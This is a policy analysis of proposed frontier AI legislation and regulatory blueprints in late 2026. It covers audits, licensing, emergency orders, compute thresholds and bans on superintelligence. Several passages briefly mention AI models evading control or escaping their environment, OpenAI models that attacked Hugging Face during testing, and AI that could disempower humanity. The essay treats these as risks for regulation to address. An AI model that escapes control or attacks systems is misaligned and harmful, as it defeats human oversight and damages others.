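A framework must cover nine subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. The subjects are much like those in California's SB 53. Every year, a third-party auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with its framework. The auditor must be technically competent but does not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

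The adequacy check applies only to very large developers. An independent verification organisation must assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and report at least every six months. The assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the June draft would have had licensed auditors check compliance every six months. The July bill gives auditors a much harder job because they must judge whether the safety measures are adequate.

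To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Organisations could therefore use different methods, as long as the Under Secretary approved each method.

The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula but can be much more lenient. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The mitigation is adequate under the bill's definition because the benefits exceed the expected loss. Now suppose a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected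 losses. A court applying the Hand formula would consider it negligent to omit the safeguard. The bill's definition doesn't require the safeguard because it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, rather than the cost of an additional precaution with the losses it would prevent.

### Whether anyone can set a binding minimum

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", and review them every year. It is unclear how strict these requirements could be. In the earlier European example, a developer chose the share of novices a model could help through a laboratory exercise before the model counted as too dangerous. An ambitious official might require every developer to set that limit at 40% or lower. A developer could object that the bill requires only information about how developers manage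 risk, so the regulations could require a fuller explanation but not a particular limit.

The penalties strengthen the developer's argument because they apply to violations of the section on frameworks, which doesn't mention the Under Secretary's regulations. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence.

The Under Secretary's power over licensed auditors is clearer. The regulations must set minimum requirements for assessments, and an auditor that ignores them can lose its licence. A minimum standard might therefore apply to the very large developers through their auditors, but smaller developers would not have to meet it.

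### After a finding of inadequacy

Suppose a very large developer has set its limit at 60%, and its model helps 45% of novices. The compliance auditor finds nothing wrong. The licensed auditor concludes that the limit should be 40% and recommends stronger filters. The bill then sets a timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the auditor what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
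2. Within another 7 days, the auditor gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the auditor's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

A developer that misses one of its own deadlines or misrepresents the facts in its response faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not clearly penalise a developer for rejecting the recommendation, but the published report would help anyone who later sued the developer for negligence.

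Officials can intervene directly only if the danger is imminent. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary can then issue a renewable 90-day final order. The developer must wait for the final order before going to court, except to bring constitutional claims, and the court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one can go to prison for up to ten years.

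These are large powers, but the secretary would have to publish each final order with reasons, and no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Trump administration based its June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on such a risk, the same order would be unenforceable under the bill.

### Anthropic's draft

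Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. An Anthropic spokesperson said the October draft put those proposals into a bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

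Anthropic's draft bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who makes the decisions. This comparison relies on descriptions of the draft by Bot Mutiny, Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
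| Who may judge adequacy | organisations with a licence from the Under Secretary | evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays them | the developer | the developer may, if payment does not depend on the result |
| Standards for evaluators | the Under Secretary sets and updates them | Commerce may never set any |
| Danger needed to block a model | imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | the same figures, but only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
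| Who blocks it | the commerce secretary | a federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| How the court treats officials' judgement | overturns it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | gives it no deference |
| State laws | overrides those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | overrides those and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Like California's SB 53, both bills use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. News reports emphasized these figures, but the two bills do not differ on them.

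The court's role matters more. In the earlier example of a model that could break into power networks, the company and the government's auditors gave estimates of how much a delay would reduce the danger that differed by a factor of six. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would probably accept the government's figure if officials had explained it properly. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove its figure to a judge who did not have to defer to its expertise or the evaluators'. It would also have to make its own case, separate from the evaluators' findings.

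The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This objection seems weaker than the one about deference, since Commerce would already have to prove that danger to get an order.

Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had forced two of its models offline without publishing the order. But the FRONTIER Act also protects developers from secret or arbitrary decisions, through written reasons, hearings and later review in court. It does so without leaving the model in use while the parties prepare for trial. Anthropic's resistance also went beyond its own draft. It objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to obtain injunctions during the Senate talks, according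 to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*

Hashim's most serious criticism is that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. OSHA's chemical limits from 1971 show how long an outdated rule can last even when an agency has the power to change it. Hashim does say the draft handles company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

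### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the 50-person and $1 billion figures.

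Cimino defended the court's role but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared it to emergency powers in workplace safety, where OSHA also needs a judge's order to stop imminently dangerous work. Mowshowitz replied that OSHA can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the work can stop before the employer contests the order. He added that an AI mistake might be irreversible, and that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside it.

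Anthropic's public position then moved much closer to the FRONTIER Act. On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the chief executive now wanted government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models. Under his proposal, the government could use a "well-defined administrative process" to block a release, or even training, that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". This power is broader than the one in the October draft, which required an imminent danger and a court order. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the draft, that the team had gone further than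 intended, and that he had not read it himself.

### Whether auditors compete to be lenient

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would probably care more about leniency than price. If an audit costs $5 million and a strict auditor might recommend a delay costing $300 million, a developer could save far more by choosing a lenient auditor than a cheap one.

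Licensing helps only if an auditor has more to lose from being lenient than from being strict. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from each of four developers and expects to keep them for ten years, so its business is worth $200 million. If it recommends the $300 million delay, that client leaves and the auditor loses $50 million. If it stays quiet, it keeps all four clients but might lose its licence and the $200 million. Staying quiet is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%.

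A 5% chance of losing its licence would be enough to deter an auditor with 20 clients from being lenient. If the auditor had only one client, no threat to its licence would deter it, because it would lose its whole business by being strict. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, since probably only a handful of companies would count as very large.

The bill does include some checks on auditors. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives auditors a reason to put their doubts in writing. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check the first. But the bill makes licensed auditors immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, including suits for carelessness. That may persuade more organisations to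 become auditors, but it removes a penalty that financial auditors face.

Financial auditing shows that a licence alone is not enough. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed when they approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's work at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

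In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, set their standards and punish violations. Congress also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required independent directors, instead of executives, to choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

Inspection seems to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Still, in 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The inspectors often chose riskier audits, so this figure overstates how common the failing was.

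Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a stronger remedy in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

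The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their auditors. Random assignment would be easy to add and would remove most of the auditors' incentive to be lenient. Rechecking would be harder to copy from Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a number. Two honest auditors of an AI model could disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so the Under Secretary would often struggle to prove that either had been lenient. Licensing would work better if the regulations also set specific limits for auditors to check.

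### State laws and the bills in December 2026

The June draft would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). The July bill would override fewer kinds of state law, but permanently. States could not enforce their own rules requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors or report safety incidents. Hashim expects this to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

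The bill does not preempt general laws, so California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could continue. It also appears to let a state limit which models a developer may release, since such a law need not involve disclosure, audits or reports. Oddly, a state could not require a stricter audit than the federal one but might be able to revive the duty of care in SB 1047.

Supporters want one national standard instead of different rules in each state. The case for a single standard is strongest for paperwork, where filing three versions of the same report adds cost but not much safety. It is weaker for audits, because a state that required stricter audits could show whether they find more problems. In June, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to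 have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

House proposals from November 2026 would let officials order corrections and would keep stricter state laws in force. If officials could order corrections before a danger became imminent, they could make the developer in the earlier example lower its 60% limit. The government could then enforce the auditor's recommendation and would have the final say on whether safety measures are adequate.

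By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills, and Anthropic's draft had never become a formal bill. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

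## Minimum standards, licences and prohibitions set by a regulator

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would let officials set a binding limit for every developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator do this through minimum standards for safety frameworks. The regulator could revise the standards, but never in a way that left the public less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had published more gradual plans in June. Other groups want stricter limits from the start, such as licences before training or a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities in general).

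### The ARI blueprint

The blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its duties apply to models that the company uses only internally as well as to those it releases. Each company must publish a framework that addresses five risk domains:

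- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- hacking;
- AI that automates AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- autonomy, which includes loss of control.

For each domain, the company explains how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient. It also states which test results or behaviour will make it act, and when it will notify the government. The regulator can add domains, but only Congress can remove one.

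So far, the proposal resembles California's SB 53 with more detail. The important addition is that the regulator would decide what counts as adequate. After the first round of frameworks, it would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, using companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. American pollution law similarly bases its minimum limits on the best performers, but ARI would let the regulator demand more than any company has yet achieved.

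The blueprint doesn't give the length of the cycle, which matters because the regime would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. A two-year cycle would allow four revisions in that time, while a cycle as long as the EPA's eight-year reviews would allow one.

### How a voluntary practice becomes a limit

For example, a regulator's first minimum standard on hacking could require companies to test each model on 20 simulated networks, with five attempts at each, and to restrict access to any model that breaks into more than eight networks.

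The developer's new model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. With five attempts per network, it would break into about 5 of the 20 networks (1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%). The developer considers five attempts too few because real attackers don't give up so soon, so it writes 20 attempts per network into its framework. The model then breaks into about 13 networks, and the developer has to restrict it. A rival with an equally capable model also complies with the law, but makes only the required five attempts, reports a score of 5 and releases the model to everybody.

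Examiners see both sets of results. At the next revision, the regulator sets the minimum at 20 attempts, and the rival has to restrict its model too.

During the second cycle, the developer builds a better testing tool that raises each attempt's chance of success to 10%. Ten attempts now reveal as much as 20 did before, so the developer asks to make only ten.

| | Developer's test and score | Rival's test and score |
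|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 20 attempts, by choice: 13 networks | 5 attempts, the minimum: 5 networks |
| Second cycle | 20 attempts, now the minimum: 13 networks | 20 attempts: 13 networks |
| Next revision | 10 attempts with the better tool: 13 networks | 10 attempts with the better tool: 13 networks |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let the regulator agree to looser technical requirements if the safety margin stays the same. The regulator could not raise the limit from eight networks to 14 just because every new model exceeds eight. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that is about to reach its own limit can loosen it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within the past two years.

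The safety margin is easy to compare here because both tests measure the same thing. The regulator would find it much harder to judge whether a better filter makes up for weaker protection of the model's weights. It would have to estimate how much each change affects the risk, which is the uncertain calculation that specific limits were supposed to avoid.

The rule has a mixed effect on voluntary precautions. A developer that tests more strictly than its rivals can expect the regulator to require them to do the same, which removes much of its competitive disadvantage. But it might hesitate to try an expensive precaution if the regulator could make it permanent before anyone knew whether it worked.

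### Who examines the developers

The blueprint requires both compliance checks and adequacy checks. Government examiners would do all of them at first, and private organisations could later take over some of the compliance work in three phases:

1. The government examines every developer.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one accredited private organisation examine the developer, which chooses the organisation.
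3. Two private organisations examine the developer in each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Private organisations may examine a domain only after a designated official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough of them are qualified. If too few ever qualify, the government continues to do all the examinations. In every phase the government does some of the examinations itself, and it never delegates the judgement of adequacy. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave that judgement to licensed organisations that developers choose and pay.

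Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes how the system would apply to a fictional company, Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently in the company's offices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without its safeguards. They find that the model's hacking ability exceeds a threshold in Unicorn's framework, although the company's tests had put it just below. Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy and may not use the model internally in the meantime.

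If the specialists take all 30 days and the company takes all seven, only eight days remain before the planned launch to strengthen the safeguards and repeat the tests, so the launch would probably slip. Under the blueprint, a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate stops further development or deployment until the parties resolve it. Because delay costs the developer money, it has the same reason as British offshore operators to persuade the regulator. The halt also gives officials considerable leverage, because the blueprint sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

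With Unicorn as the twelfth company in the scenario, the scheme's resident teams alone would need 120 to 144 examiners. The European unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began.

The regulator might also miss some dangers during development, because in the scenario the government tests finished models but not training. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an evaluation before internal use might have come too late. Resident examiners could have noticed the flawed test environment if they had inspected it.

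### Emergency orders

ARI would let a few senior officials act against imminent dangers that the standards did not anticipate. They could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or recall a model already in use. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. In that case, the order would stay in force while the court decided, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would have to find substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

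This brings in a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. But the blueprint doesn't address whether officials could issue a second order on the same evidence after the first had lapsed. Without a ban on such repeat orders, they could keep a model offline for weeks, three days at a time, without going before a judge.

Another proposal has fewer reported safeguards. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, says they would also have to preserve evidence such as model weights after certain incidents, and lists ARI among the bill's supporters. Requiring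 companies to build an off switch is useful regardless of who has the power to order its use.

### The companies' staged plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois, including annual compliance audits. Once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

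In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to test. Suppose CAISI can test two models a month, the law gives it one month, and six models arrive at once. It tests two, and the developers may release the other four untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra month would let CAISI test two more, but the last two would still be released untested, so the agency would also need more staff.

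Khan also warns that Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but building the federal replacement would take years. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by supporting an override only with a comprehensive federal framework "in place". It doesn't specify whether CAISI must be able to run the evaluations first, or who would decide whether it can.

Anthropic's framework applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of ARI's threshold) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of enactment, these companies would have to start hiring independent evaluators, who would publish their own view of each company's risk report. Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from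 choosing a lenient one.

The framework offers several options for stopping dangerous models. An agency could act if a company had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, prohibit further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Congress could also adopt an optional safeguard that would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency then could not intervene if both the company and a properly qualified evaluator called a model safe, even if government tests showed otherwise.

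Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with lighter powers and reconsider as models become more capable and evaluators improve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares regulating AI at this stage to regulating aircraft, and accepts that much stricter measures may be necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material. He does not name a test result that would show AI had reached that point.

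| Change | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ARI: revised minimum standards | a date, on a fixed cycle | the regulator |
| ARI: private examiners in a risk domain | enough qualified organisations | a designated official, using fixed criteria |
| ARI: the regime expires | nine years after enactment | Congress, which can renew it |
| OpenAI: mandatory evaluation by CAISI | enough expertise and capacity at CAISI | unspecified |
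| Anthropic: stronger powers to stop models | more capable models and better evaluators | policymakers, at no set time |

Of these triggers, only a date doesn't depend on someone concluding that conditions are right. Neither company's plan sets a date for its stricter stage, so both could stay at the lighter stage indefinitely. None of the three plans makes an incident an automatic trigger, although ARI would let an incident prompt a special examination, whose results would feed into the next revision of the standards.

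### Licences before training

Under a licensing scheme, a developer must convince the regulator before it acts, which reverses the usual order. In *AI Regulation*, Avin sets out one such scheme as a flowchart. Officials would sort planned models by their expected abilities. Low-risk models would fall outside the scheme, high-risk models would need permission, and training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime. A licensed developer would first train a small version and submit it to outside evaluators, then enlarge it in steps, with more tests along the way. The developer would have to stop if the model showed unexpected dangerous behaviour.

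This would catch some dangers before the full model existed, which ARI's checks on finished models cannot do. But the regulator would have to predict a model's abilities before training, when the evidence is weakest.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* relies more on computing power. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, which requires a plan for managing the risks and shutting the system down;
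- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which must track their hardware and check who their customers are;
- an application licence for products built on licensed models, with automatic approval if they add no significant abilities.

Training compute is one of the easier quantities in AI to check. As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can compare this figure with the data centre's records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training should take about 29 days. If the records showed the chips running for that long, a company that claimed to have stayed well below the threshold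 would have to explain what else it had used them for.

The compute licence makes it harder to train a large model in secret. A data centre just below the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ten such centres together could do it in about four months, so the regulator would also have to look for companies that split their work across centres. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the threshold, so many operators with no connection to frontier AI would need a licence too.

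A compute ceiling uses the same measurements, but nobody may train a model above it, even with a good safety plan. It would suit a treaty like the one *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, because a country could count another's chips more easily than test its secret models.

### Bans on capabilities and on superintelligence

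ControlAI would also prohibit four kinds of AI, even below the compute thresholds. A company that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, be forced to delete its systems and face prosecution. The proposal doesn't specify tests for these prohibitions, but we can infer what an inspector would have to do.

| Prohibited AI | A possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | compare it with human experts across many fields | the prohibited system already exists when it fails |
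| has no safety case | read the developer's argument and test it | the regulator needs experts to judge it |
| can escape its environment or reach systems it should not | try to make it escape, and inspect its logs | a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible |
| improves or develops other AI | inspect records of who wrote the code and ran the experiments | the description covers much ordinary work |

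The prohibition on AI that develops other AI would be very disruptive if a court read it literally, because models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. ARI would measure the practice instead of banning it. Every quarter, companies would confidentially report how much computing power they devote to autonomous research and what share of the output a person checks. They would report any major change within four business days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that ARI released a framework on such disclosures in October. The reported figures could later support a specific limit, such as a minimum rate of human review.

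Two bills would ban superintelligence itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The disempowerment criterion describes the danger well, but nobody can safely test for it directly. The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

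The pause would give companies a strong reason to want rules quickly, much as the 1990 air pollution law made delay costly for industry. But the department could extend the pause indefinitely by never finishing the rules. The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The other bill is the British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. According to MLex (2026), it aims to prohibit superintelligence, restrict the developments that lead to it and start talks on an international agreement. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

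### Whether limits would come too early

Amodei argues that rules written before a danger takes shape can do more harm than good. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, Amodei thinks that under a rigid list of requirements, the company would very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little and still miss some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy.

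ARI replies that the statute should set only the risk domains and the procedure, and that the regulator should update the rest. This answers most of the objection, but the rule against lowering the safety margin could keep a useless test in force until somebody proved that dropping it was harmless. Congress could reduce this problem by making the regulator justify every test again at each revision.

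Supporters of bans think waiting is the greater danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a few more years of rapid progress could push AI well beyond human level, and that automated research makes the timing even harder to predict. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning there will be. A regulator that revises its standards every year or two can keep up if dangerous abilities appear gradually, but it may not if AI speeds up its own development. ARI concedes this, and wants the quarterly reports on automated research partly to show when its own revision cycle is too slow.

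### Compute as a measure of danger

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, developers could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in three and a half years. ARI would therefore require the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

That leaves a gap, because ARI's proposal covers a company only if it meets both tests. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring in a company that spent $30 million a year on training, however dangerous its model. ControlAI's prohibitions would apply to such a company, but without a compute threshold to identify it, the regulator might not know it existed.

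### Influence by the largest companies

A regulator that keeps updating its standards is, in Khan's words, "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it". The regulator ARI proposes would base its standards partly on the practices of the companies it regulates, so a large developer could promote a safeguard that it already has and smaller rivals cannot afford. ARI replies that companies may contribute evidence but the regulator alone decides. On similar grounds, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate in September for mandatory standards set by government.

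The cost to smaller rivals depends on the standard. In the example of the simulated networks, if it costs $250,000 to make five attempts at each network, 20 attempts at each would cost $1 million, which is 1% of the least that a covered company spends on training. Protecting model weights against foreign intelligence services would be far more expensive, so the objection about smaller rivals is stronger for that standard.

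Examiners can also become too close to the people they examine. ARI would rotate them, restrict their moves into industry jobs, cap how much of a private examiner's income can come from one developer, and pay private examiners through a common fund. These precautions are sensible, though resident supervisors at America's largest banks did not prevent the 2008 crisis.

### Foreign competition and political misuse

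Strict limits in one country might just move the work to another. Amodei believes a country three years behind in AI could be hopelessly outmatched in war, which makes stopping alone look very dangerous. He wants democracies to coordinate their safety rules and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* accepts that a domestic ban on new data centres would not by itself stop superintelligence, and proposes conditional agreements under which no country would put itself at a disadvantage. The British bill fits awkwardly with that proposal because it would impose a ban at home before other countries had agreed to one.

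This objection applies less to ARI's minimum standards because companies could keep training large models. The standards' main drawback would be delay. In the Unicorn scenario, an ordinary evaluation takes 30 days, and companies could do much of their other launch preparation during that time.

Finally, officials with the power to stop models could use it against companies they dislike, a practical concern after the Trump administration's unpublished order against Anthropic in June. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the administration had already created a licensing system without written rules, so refusing to pass a law would not prevent officials from having this power.
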